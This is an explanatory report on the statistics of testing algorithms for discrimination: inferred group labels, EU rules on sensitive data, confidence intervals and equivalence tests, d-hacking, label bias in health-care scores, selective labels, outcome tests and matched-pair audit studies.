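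Studies of real loans have found errors of similar size. Greenwald and others compared BISG with labels from photographs in small-business lending and found that its errors biased the measured gap in approvals by up to 43 per cent, as reported in *STRATA* (2025). Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested seven methods on 267,212 pandemic relief loans whose recipients had stated their race. They measured gaps between groups in the use of online finance companies, known as fintech lenders. BISG with first names overstated the gap between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40 per cent, while a classifier called NamePrism understated it by about 30 per cent. Three of the methods, including standard BISG, got the direction of the Hispanic–Asian gap wrong.

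Picking the most accurate labelling method doesn't solve this. BISG with first names had the best overall accuracy for individuals in that study but gave the worst estimate of the Hispanic–white gap. *Imputing Race* has a weakness of its own, because its loan data contained business addresses instead of home addresses, though it cites earlier work in which this made little difference.

According to *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023), the standard method also gives biased estimates unless race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname, location and other recorded characteristics. But that sort of difference is what a discrimination test is meant to detect. A correction called BIRDiE instead assumes that surnames don't predict the outcome once race and location are known. In the loan data, its estimates came within a few percentage points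 of the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. They were less accurate for gaps involving Asian borrowers, probably because their surnames carry information about country of origin.

A tester who has to infer group labels should ask at least a random sample of people which group they belong to, and use their answers to measure the errors in the inferred labels. If that is impossible, the tester should report the disparity as a range. Xin and colleagues describe work by Kallus and others showing that inferred labels generally cannot narrow a disparity to a single figure.

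### Permission to hold sensitive data

Discrimination law forbids some disparities that data protection law makes hard to measure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions, as *EU digital laws* sets out. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An employer in Paris can therefore compare men with women under the ordinary rules, but needs an exception to compare ethnic groups.

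The EU's AI Act created such an exception, at first only for providers of "high-risk" systems (the companies that develop AI for uses such as credit scoring). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced it with Article 4a. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems (the organisations that use them) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. One example in the recitals is risk-scoring tools for public permits, which could keep certain groups from getting a service.

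The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
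- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias. For everyone else, Article 4a gives permission but explicitly creates no obligation to test. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities asked in January 2026 for the processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the strict necessity test.

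These conditions protect people from misuse of their data, but they can make it hard for outsiders to check the evidence. An outside auditor may not be allowed to see the ethnicity data, although it is unclear whether an auditor working under contract would count as another party. Someone who complains two years later may find that the organisation has deleted the data, as the law required. The organisation could keep the totals for each group, which would let an outsider recalculate the ratios but not check whether the labels were right.

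### How much chance can do

Suppose now that every label is correct, and a hiring tool selects 10 of 100 men and 8 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.8. To see how far chance could have moved it, a statistician usually works with the logarithm of the ratio, which behaves better in small samples:

1. The logarithm of 0.8 is −0.223.
2. Its standard error is √(1/8 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100), or 0.453.
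3. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a range from −1.111 to 0.664.
4. Converting back from logarithms gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.33 to 1.94.

This test result is consistent with the tool selecting women at anywhere from a third of the men's rate to nearly twice that rate. More data would narrow this range, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

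| People per group | Selected | Impact ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 men, 8 women | 0.8 | 0.33 to 1.94 |
| 1,000 | 100 men, 80 women | 0.8 | 0.60 to 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 men, 800 women | 0.8 | 0.73 to 0.87 |

If the 200 people were all of the employer's applicants, there is no sampling error in describing how the tool treated them. But chance still matters when using those results to predict how it will treat the next 200.

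Power is the probability that a test will detect a real gap. If the tool's true selection rates are 10 and 8 per cent, a significance test needs about 3,200 people per group to have 80 per cent power. With 100 per group, the power is below 10 per cent. If the true rates are 50 and 40 per cent, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but about 385 people per group would be enough. A tool that picks one applicant in ten is therefore much harder to test than one that picks half, and applicants may well worry about it more.

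### Proving that a gap is small

A significance test starts by assuming that there is no gap and drops the assumption only if the data contradict it strongly. This is a sensible way to treat an accusation. It is a poor way to treat a vendor's claim of fairness, as the earlier vendor with only 40 test cases showed. (The National Physical Laboratory used significance tests in its work on police facial recognition, which comes up later.)

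Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) point out in *D-Hacking* that US courts expect people who allege disparate impact to show that the disparity is more than chance, although the Supreme Court has declined to set a fixed statistical standard. They argue that firms that claim their models are fair should face comparable scrutiny.

The equivalence test mentioned earlier does this by reversing the starting assumption:

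1. Before seeing the data, the tester chooses a margin, such as an impact ratio of 0.8.
2. The tester assumes that the true ratio is 0.8 or worse.
3. The tester calculates a lower limit for the ratio, set so that it will exceed the true ratio only 5 per cent of the time.
4. If the lower limit is above 0.8, the tester rejects the assumption and can claim that the ratio is better than 0.8.

Suppose the tool selects 220 of 2,200 men and 215 of 2,200 women. The ratio is 0.98, its lower limit is 0.84, and the tool passes. If it selected 200 women instead, the ratio would be 0.91, the lower limit would be 0.78, and the tool would fail. A significance test would not find a difference in either case. In the second case, "no significant difference" and "not shown to be equivalent" would both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because the data would be inconclusive.

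If both true selection rates are 10 per cent, the tester needs about 2,200 people per group for the tool to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. This one-sided test checks only that women don't do much worse than men. To also rule out a ratio above 1.25, where men do much worse than women, the tester needs about 3,100 per group. If the true ratio is 0.9, which is inside the margin but close to its edge, the tester needs about 8,500 per group for the same chance of passing the one-sided test.

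A small employer will never have thousands of applicants from each group, so both fair and unfair tools would fail under a strict rule. That seems a good reason not to ban every tool that has not passed, but it does not justify letting the employer call such a tool fair. The employer can publish the interval, and the vendor can pool data from several customers if they use the tool in the same way on similar applicants.

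### Many comparisons and very small groups

Real tests involve more than one comparison. A tester who makes 20 independent comparisons of a perfectly fair tool, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent by the number of comparisons. This makes each test stricter, so detecting a difference between selection rates of 10 and 8 per cent would then take about 6,100 people per group instead of 3,200. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) summarises a less crude approach, developed by Cherian and Candès, that repeatedly resamples the data to put bounds on the disparities for a whole collection of groups at once.

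With equivalence tests, a fair tool becomes more likely to fail at least one as the number of tests grows. A vendor who claims that all 20 gaps are small has to pass all 20 tests. The vendor needs no correction for multiple testing, because a single failed test blocks the claim. But if a fair tool has an 80 per cent chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of passing them all.

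Combining characteristics soon produces groups that are too small to test. Suppose 5,000 people apply for jobs, half are women, 4 per cent belong to a particular ethnic minority and 10 per cent are disabled. If these characteristics are unrelated, there will be about 10 disabled women from that minority. A fair tool that selects 10 per cent of applicants would select none of these women 35 per cent of the time, which is the same result that a tool that automatically rejects them would produce.

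Leaving small groups out of the report hides the problem. Testers can at least publish the raw counts and add them up over several years. They can also use statistical models that use data from related groups, such as disabled women in general. These models make the estimates more stable by assuming that related groups have similar outcomes, which is partly what the testers set out to check. Testers can avoid the shortage of data by using invented cases, described earlier.

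### D-hacking

A tester can exploit chance, knowingly or not. Black and colleagues named this "d-hacking", after "p-hacking", the practice of reanalysing data until something looks significant. They are mainly concerned about developers who pick whichever model looks fairest in one sample.

Chance makes it very easy for a developer to hide a difference between groups by running several small tests and publishing only a favourable one. If a tool's true selection rates are 10 per cent for men and 8 per cent for women, it has about a 35 per cent chance of selecting at least as many women as men in a single test on 100 of each. Over ten separate tests, the chance of getting at least one such result is about 99 per cent.

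To demonstrate the problem with real data, Black and colleagues trained four types of model to reduce the gap in positive predictions between men and women. They repeated this with ten random divisions of the data into a part for training and a part for testing. These are the gaps for mortgage data from Boston, in percentage points:

| Type of model | Average over ten divisions | In one chosen division |
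|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression was by far the worst on average, but a developer who reported only the chosen division could present it as the fairest of the four. On a German credit dataset, logistic regression had a gap of 9.2 points on average but only 0.8 in its best division. All four models had similar average gaps on that dataset, so the low figure is probably due more to a small test set than to anything special about the model.

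In their second experiment, models trained and tested on mortgage applications from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, made predictions for a more rural area nearby, and models trained on income data from California made predictions for Tennessee. All eight gaps grew. The random forest looked fairest in Suffolk County, with a gap of 1.0 points, but its gap in the rural area was 5.9 points. The support vector machine did best there, with a gap of 2.7 points. Other work they cite found that moving a model between US states could make it more or less fair, so it may be partly luck that every gap grew here.

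These experiments show that d-hacking is possible, but not how many companies do it. It is also hard to distinguish from good practice, because a conscientious developer should compare many models and choose one with a smaller gap. A partial solution is to choose the model using one set of data and report its fairness on data not used in the choice.

Black and colleagues also propose that developers repeat fairness tests over several divisions of the data and report confidence intervals, as they often do for accuracy. Developers should record every analysis they ran and commit to a testing plan in advance. Vendors should give customers an easy way to test the software on their own data. Regulators could run "discrimination stress tests" on a population that the developer has not seen.

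A plan registered in advance protects less here than in a medical trial, because a developer may have explored last year's applications before writing it. Hidden test data are harder to game, but developers who submit enough versions of their models can gradually fit them to the hidden data, so the regulator would have to keep replacing the data.

### Audits of artificial cities

Jafta and colleagues tested whether a regulator could end these arguments by publishing one audit threshold, a disparity score above which any system counts as unfair. Because nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair, they simulated cities in which they had decided beforehand whether the system was fair.

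Each city had 800 residents, with the protected group concentrated in some areas. The audit removed the part of merit that location explained, then paired people whose remaining merit was similar. It looked for pairs in which the person from the area with more protected-group residents got the worse outcome. The B-Fair score gives more weight to pairs with closer merit and to pairs whose areas differ more. Even under a fair system, some pairs show this pattern by chance, so a fair city scores above zero.

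Some of the fair cities had harmless clustering, meaning that bad outcomes were more common in certain areas for reasons unrelated to merit or the protected group, such as a weak local job market. The unfair cities had the same clustering plus real discrimination. Jafta and colleagues tested two versions of the audit on about 500 cities of each kind. One used a borrowed threshold, set so that 5 per cent of fair cities without clustering would exceed it. The other calculated a new threshold for each city by fitting a model of a fair system to the city's data and simulating 499 sets of outcomes from that model.

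| | Borrowed threshold | Threshold calculated for each city |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic audit: fair cities flagged | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Realistic audit: unfair cities flagged | 27.4% | 22.4% |
| Audit given the true merit and local make-up: fair cities flagged | 21.0% | 6.2% |
| Audit given the true merit and local make-up: unfair cities flagged | 68.4% | 43.8% |

The borrowed threshold failed because harmless clusters overlap by chance with the areas where the protected group lives, and the overlap differs from city to city. One fair city scored 0.0468, above the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 but well within the range a fair system would produce there, which extended to about 0.0508. An unfair city scored 0.0405 and would have passed, although a fair system there would rarely have exceeded 0.0396. Larger samples helped only a little. In audits with the true merit and local make-up, the borrowed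 threshold flagged 25.0 per cent of fair cities with 400 residents and 17.8 per cent of those with 1,600.

To calculate a threshold for each city, someone must decide how much local variation a fair system may show. When the test used the true merit and local make-up, one setting detected 46.6 per cent of unfair cities, while another that tolerated finer local differences detected 14.6 per cent. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to set the permitted variation before anyone looks at the outcomes, because someone choosing it afterwards could reach almost any verdict.

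The numbers come from one score and one set of invented cities, so they don't predict error rates for real audits. A legislature could still tolerate the same gap in selection rates everywhere, but an auditor can't assume that the score needed for good evidence of unfairness is the same in every place.

Even the better version of the realistic audit missed more than three-quarters of the unfair cities. Suppose a regulator thinks before the audit that a city's system is equally likely to be fair or unfair. If the audit flags the system, the probability that it is unfair rises from 50 to about 87 per cent. If the audit does not flag it, the probability falls only to about 45 per cent.

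## When the recorded outcome is wrong or missing

To calculate any error rate, testers compare the software's output with an outcome label, such as "overpaid" or "reoffended", and assume that the label is true. That assumption was safe in the welfare example because staff checked all 200 claims. Usually, testers have to use existing records. The software has often learned from the same records, so its output and the labels can be wrong in the same way. A larger sample of those records would make the estimated error rate more precise but would not correct the shared errors.

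### Predicting cost instead of illness

American hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so many hospitals use commercial software to score patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one such product at a large academic hospital. They could examine the product's inputs, scores and prediction target alongside the patients' medical records, which outsiders can rarely do. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

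The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race. Its predictions were about equally good for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5 per cent, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. A tester who used cost as the outcome label would have passed the software.

The result changed when the researchers compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.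 Whatever the reasons, Black patients received less treatment, so their bills were lower, which lowered their scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label, to see how much that choice mattered. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3 per cent.

| Training label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
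|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, to 26.7 per cent. The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation rather than a new model. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no software could know in advance, so 26.7 per cent is the better guide to what a new label can achieve.

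Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, the bias it measured fell by 84 per cent.

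Two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to either show that Impact Pro, a product accused of this bias, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. A company could respond to such a demand by showing that its cost predictions are accurate for both groups, so a regulator should also specify the outcome label.

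### Later work on health-care scores

The count of chronic conditions is also flawed, because it includes only conditions that somebody has diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) shows the effect of missed diagnoses using an American health survey that gave everyone a blood test for diabetes and also recorded doctors' diagnoses. A model trained on the diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was an input. The gap of one chronic condition in the hospital study is therefore probably an underestimate.

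Statistical methods can correct for missed diagnoses, but they need outside information. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) produced well-calibrated diabetes predictions by modelling how a lack of health insurance makes a diagnosis less likely. The size of that effect cannot be estimated from the diagnosis data alone.

There is little direct evidence on other care-management scores. A review for the US government by Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, included 17 studies of whether health-care algorithms affect racial disparities, and only the hospital study above dealt with such scores. But the kind of label that caused the problem in that study is common. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) examined four models that predict whether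 patients will return to hospital, and found that all four predict the use of care rather than the need for it.

In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) audited a model that the University of California, Davis, health system had built for its care managers. Among 114,311 people, the predicted risks were too low for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients relative to white patients. However, the outcome label was unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits, which also measure use of care. It isn't obvious which way this label is biased, because in the data that Obermeyer and colleagues used, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients but almost twice as many emergency visits.

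An organisation that has only a poor label can sometimes reduce the harm by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One used all the available information, and the other used only measures of current health, without past costs or demographics. The extra information mainly helped the first model to predict cost. At every programme size, the second model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients.

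The opposite mistake is to improve a model's fairness on the wrong label. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) warn that steps that can improve a score's calibration on a biased label, such as fitting a separate model for each group, can directly make the score less fair on the true outcome.

### When investigators check one group more often

A label can record the right outcome but miss more cases in one group than in another. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle which found that Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at higher rates than white people who did the same, because police were concentrated in certain areas. The researchers used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, since arrest records could not have shown the difference.

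Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 claimants in the north of a city and 1,000 in the south, and 100 in each area commit fraud. The office investigates 600 people in the north and 200 in the south, chosen at random, and catches every fraudster it investigates. It records 60 cases in the north and 20 in the south, and counts everyone else as honest.

Now suppose software trained on these records flags 120 people in the north, 48 of them recorded fraudsters, and 40 in the south, 16 of them recorded fraudsters. If it flags undetected fraudsters at the same rate as honest people, the results are as follows.

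| | North, on the records | South, on the records | North, in reality | South, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 6% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 49% | 82% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 60% | 57% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 7.7% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 2.4% |

On the records, the software passes tests of false negative rates and false discovery rates. It fails on false positive rates, but the vendor can cite Chouldechova's identity and blame the difference in base rates. The arithmetic is correct, but the true base rates don't differ. Because the office used to look harder in the north, an honest claimant there is three times as likely to be flagged as one in the south.

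Software can even pass a test that compares both false positive and false negative rates. If it flagged 80 per cent of recorded fraudsters and 5 per cent of everyone else in each area, both error rates would be the same in the two areas according to the records. But it would catch half of the actual fraudsters in the north and a fifth of those in the south.

In this example, a tester could find the problem by dividing the recorded cases by the number of investigations, which gives 10 per cent in both areas. That works because the office chose whom to investigate at random. Investigators normally choose people they suspect, so the result would depend on how accurate their suspicions were as well as how common fraud was.

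### When nobody learns the outcome

A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The decision determines which outcomes are observed, and so which errors can be counted. A welfare office that investigates only flagged claims cannot count its false negatives, while a bank that refuses people flagged as likely to default cannot count its false positives, the people who would have repaid.

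When one kind of error goes unrecorded, testers usually can't calculate the rate of either kind correctly. The welfare office knows how many correct claims it flagged but not how many it left alone, and it needs both numbers to calculate a false positive rate. It can still calculate the selection rate, the false discovery rate and the false positive share, because none of these depends on whether the unflagged claims were correct.

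*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist but are hidden from labels that never exist. An investigator could still find out whether an unflagged claim was overpaid. But a refused borrower has no repayments to inspect, so the bank can only estimate whether they would have repaid.

**Random audits.** The most dependable remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that would otherwise have no label. In the earlier welfare example, suppose the software flags 5,000 of 10,000 younger claimants, and 2,000 of those flagged have correct claims. The office investigates a random sample of 200 of the 5,000 unflagged claims and finds that 80 were overpaid. The 95 per cent interval for the share overpaid runs from about 33 to 47 per cent, which puts the false positive rate, unknown before the audit, between 37 and 43 per cent.

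The same sample is less useful for estimating false negatives when fraud is rare. If the office found only 4 overpaid claims among the 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the office would have only a rough estimate of how many cases it had missed. The estimate also depends on investigators checking unflagged claims as thoroughly as flagged ones, and the audit requires investigating people whom nobody suspects.

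A bank can do the equivalent by lending to some applicants it would normally refuse. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) cites work showing that learning from such data requires partly random decisions. A bank can afford this for small loans, but a court could hardly release defendants at random when it considers them dangerous.

**Lenient and strict officers.** Human decision-makers sometimes create a similar experiment because some are stricter than others. Suppose a bank assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two loan officers. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 30 default, and the lenient one approves 800, of whom 70 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the additional 200 borrowers include 40 who default. So about 80 per cent of the people whom only the strict officer would refuse repay their loans, and a tester can compare this figure between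 groups.

The calculation fails if applicants can choose their officer, or if the two officers look for different things rather than just setting different standards. It also gives no information about the 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines whether software could learn from the decisions on which experts agree. That would be dangerous in a discrimination test, because a prejudice shared by every officer would become part of the label.

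**Estimating missing outcomes.** Lenders have long used "reject inference", in which a model trained on accepted applicants predicts what the refused ones would have done. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) develops a version for fairness measures and notes that data with selective labels cannot determine disparities in error rates without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that accepted and refused people with the same recorded details would have behaved alike. This is false if the loan officer noticed something that was not in the file.

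**Bounds.** A tester who trusts none of these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates. Suppose the office in the original welfare example, with 100 claimants in each group, had investigated only the flagged claims. Depending on how many unflagged claims were overpaid, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent for younger claimants and from 15 to 100 per cent for older ones. These ranges are too wide to be useful.

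Under the modest assumption that unflagged claims in each group are overpaid no more often than flagged ones, the ranges shrink to 29 to 50 per cent and 15 to 30 per cent. They barely overlap, so the tester has fairly good evidence of a gap without having checked any unflagged claims. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a general framework for such bounds, under various assumptions about how the selection worked. The published result should include the assumption used, since a reader who rejects it should also reject the narrower range.

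### Outcome tests

The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test that compares success rates among the people selected, so it needs outcomes only for them. If a bank holds women to a higher standard than men, the women who get loans should repay more often than the men who do. Similarly, if the police search one group on weaker evidence, a smaller share of those searches should find anything. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) explains the problem with comparing a bank's approval rates instead, which is that even after adjusting for credit score, income and savings, the bank may have considered something else that the tester cannot see.

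Researchers have applied the idea to policing, lending and scientific publishing, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying, and 200 men and 200 women apply.

| Chance of repaying | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 20 |
| 80% | 40 | 140 |
| 70% | 40 | 40 |

If the bank lends to everyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying, it treats men and women alike. On average, 174 of the men (87 per cent) and 159 of the women (80 per cent) will repay. By the outcome test, the bank would appear to have held men to a higher standard.

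Now suppose the bank starts to discriminate against women by requiring them to have an 80 per cent chance of repaying, while still accepting men at 70 per cent. It refuses 40 women who would have got a loan if they had been men. The women it still accepts repay 82 per cent of the time, which is less often than the men, so the test continues to suggest discrimination against men.

The bank's standard is visible only in the least promising applicants it accepts, who have a 70 per cent chance of repaying if they are men and an 80 per cent chance if they are women. Becker's test instead compares the average repayment rate of all accepted men with that of all accepted women, and the men's average is high because so many of them are very safe borrowers. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel raised the same problem about error rates, and it applies equally to predictive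 parity, which makes the same comparison as Becker's test.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a "threshold test" that jointly estimates the spread of risks within each group and the standard applied to that group. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that the ordinary outcome test could give misleading results. However, the threshold test's results depend partly on the chosen form of the model and on assumptions made before seeing the data, according to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018).

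Software produces a score for each person, so testers can often avoid the problem by comparing outcomes across groups for people just above the threshold, or at any other single score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did at the 97th percentile. They still need a reliable label to measure those outcomes.

### Getting better labels

When the existing label is doubtful, a tester can pay for new ones on a sample of cases. The diabetes survey is close to ideal, because everyone took the same blood test whether or not a doctor had suspected anything. Many decisions have no equivalent of a blood test, and the best substitute is a blind review:

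1. The tester draws a random sample from each group, including cases that the software did not flag.
2. Someone removes the score, the flag and the original decision from each file, along with names and other signs of group membership where possible.
3. Two qualified reviewers judge each case separately, using written criteria.
4. The tester recalculates the error rates with the new labels and reports how often the reviewers disagreed in each group.

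Blind review is particularly useful where the original label was a matter of opinion, as it was for Amsterdam's welfare model, discussed later. Blinding stops the reviewers from copying the software or favouring a group they can identify. It cannot restore information the file never contained, such as symptoms a patient had no chance to describe to a doctor.

The sample of true labels need not be large enough to train a new model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using a small one to check models trained on poor labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used data from 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the available hospital data, to work out which of the three labels in the earlier table was least biased.

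If no single label is convincing, the tester should report the results under several. A gap that appears under cost, avoidable cost and illness alike is hard to dismiss. If it appears under only one of them, the dispute is really about which label to use. The labels should have different weaknesses. Cost and hospital admissions, for example, both depend on access to care, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

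*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical software before use, sets three requirements for a measure of patients' need. The measure must not derive from the training label or its components, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, and it must come from data the model does not use as inputs. The blood tests in the hospital study come closer to meeting these requirements than the count of chronic conditions does, because the software took diagnosis codes as inputs but not laboratory results.

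If no available measure meets the conditions, *RISED* treats the fairness result as "diagnostic", neither a pass nor a fail, until the hospital finds a better measure. That is reasonable, but the framework's software also leaves fairness out of the overall verdict when the tester uses the training label as the measure of need. A product could then pass overall while its fairness is still unknown, so a hospital should ask for the separate results before buying.

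## Matched-pair tests, from job applications to language models

In a matched-pair test, testers invent two cases that deserve the same decision, so they don't need an outcome label. If an employer interviews Emily and rejects Lakisha on equivalent applications, testers don't need to know how either woman would have done in the job. Researchers also call this an audit study, or a correspondence study when the cases are written applications.

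### How the test works

1. The tester writes realistic applications, good enough to have a chance but not so good that every employer will want them.
2. Each pair differs in one signal of group membership, usually the name.
3. Chance decides which application gets which name and which one goes first. An employer who received two identical CVs might get suspicious, so the CVs often differ in small ways. Random assignment stops those differences from favouring one group on average.
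4. The tester submits both, with separate phone numbers and email addresses, and records the replies.
5. After many pairs, the tester compares the results.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 pairs, each to a different employer.

| | Black name contacted | Black name not contacted |
|---|---|---|
| White name contacted | 180 | 60 |
| White name not contacted | 40 | 720 |

Employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants with white names and 22 per cent of those with Black names. They treated both applicants alike in 900 pairs, so the evidence of a difference comes from the other 100, which split 60 to 40 in favour of the white names. If names made no difference, those 100 would split about evenly, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent margin of error on the two-point gap is about two points either way. It would have been nearly four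 points if the same 2,000 applications had gone to 2,000 different employers, because some employers contact almost everybody and others almost nobody, and pairing removes that source of noise.

A single pair is very weak evidence of discrimination, because an employer who contacted only the white applicant may have filled the vacancy before opening the second email. Supporting an accusation against a particular employer requires sending that employer many pairs.

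### Testing employers

In the best-known correspondence study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to American job advertisements, using white-sounding names such as Emily and Greg and Black-sounding names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with white-sounding names were 50 per cent more likely to get a callback, an advantage worth about eight extra years of experience, according to *Testing discrimination in practice*. The result described the job market in general, but the researchers sent too few applications to any one company to identify which employers were responsible.

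For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters applied for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 jobs at each company, all in different counties. They sent up to four pairs of applications for each job, usually spread over several days. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name. In total they sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs.

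Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1 per cent of the white applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black ones. The gap remained 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other characteristics, or 9 per cent of the contact rate for Black names. The difference from the earlier study is smaller in percentage points than in relative terms. The earlier study found a 50 per cent advantage, but employers contacted only about 8 per cent of its applicants, so the gap was roughly three points.

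The racial gap varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation was 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the sex gap was 2.7 percentage points, but the average was close to zero, so a test that pooled all the companies would have found no sex discrimination.

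Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected false discovery rate to 5 per cent, so at least 22 of the 23 should have a real gap. These companies accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the lost contacts. They identified only one company as discriminating against men, and none as discriminating against women.

Applications sent through a company's website test its whole hiring process, including any screening software, but the replies don't show which part caused a gap. In this study, the gaps varied little between the outside firms that run companies' hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms were not the main reason for the differences between companies. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller gaps, so it may matter whether local managers decide whom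 to contact.

### Testing who sees the advert

On an advertising platform, discrimination can happen before anyone applies, because an algorithm decides who sees the job. Testers can't put invented people on the platform in realistic numbers, so in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) matched the adverts instead. Each pair advertised jobs with similar requirements at two companies, one of which employed a larger share of men in that job. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where a larger share are women.

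Running the adverts as a pair rules out some innocent explanations. A platform may show a single driving job mostly to men because more men were online, more men were qualified or other advertisers had paid more to reach women. Those explanations apply about equally to both adverts in a pair. Yet Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men than the Instacart one, and the researchers concluded that qualifications could not justify the skew. They found no skew on LinkedIn, although a small one may have gone undetected.

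### What a name tells an employer

A Black-sounding name may also suggest a poorer family, and an employer might be reacting to that. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models discussed below, checked how people and models perceived the names it used. Ten people and four models identified the intended race of every name, but their impressions of social class closely followed race. Two of the models also took most or all of the Hispanic names to belong to people born abroad, so a gap for those names could reflect assumptions about immigration.

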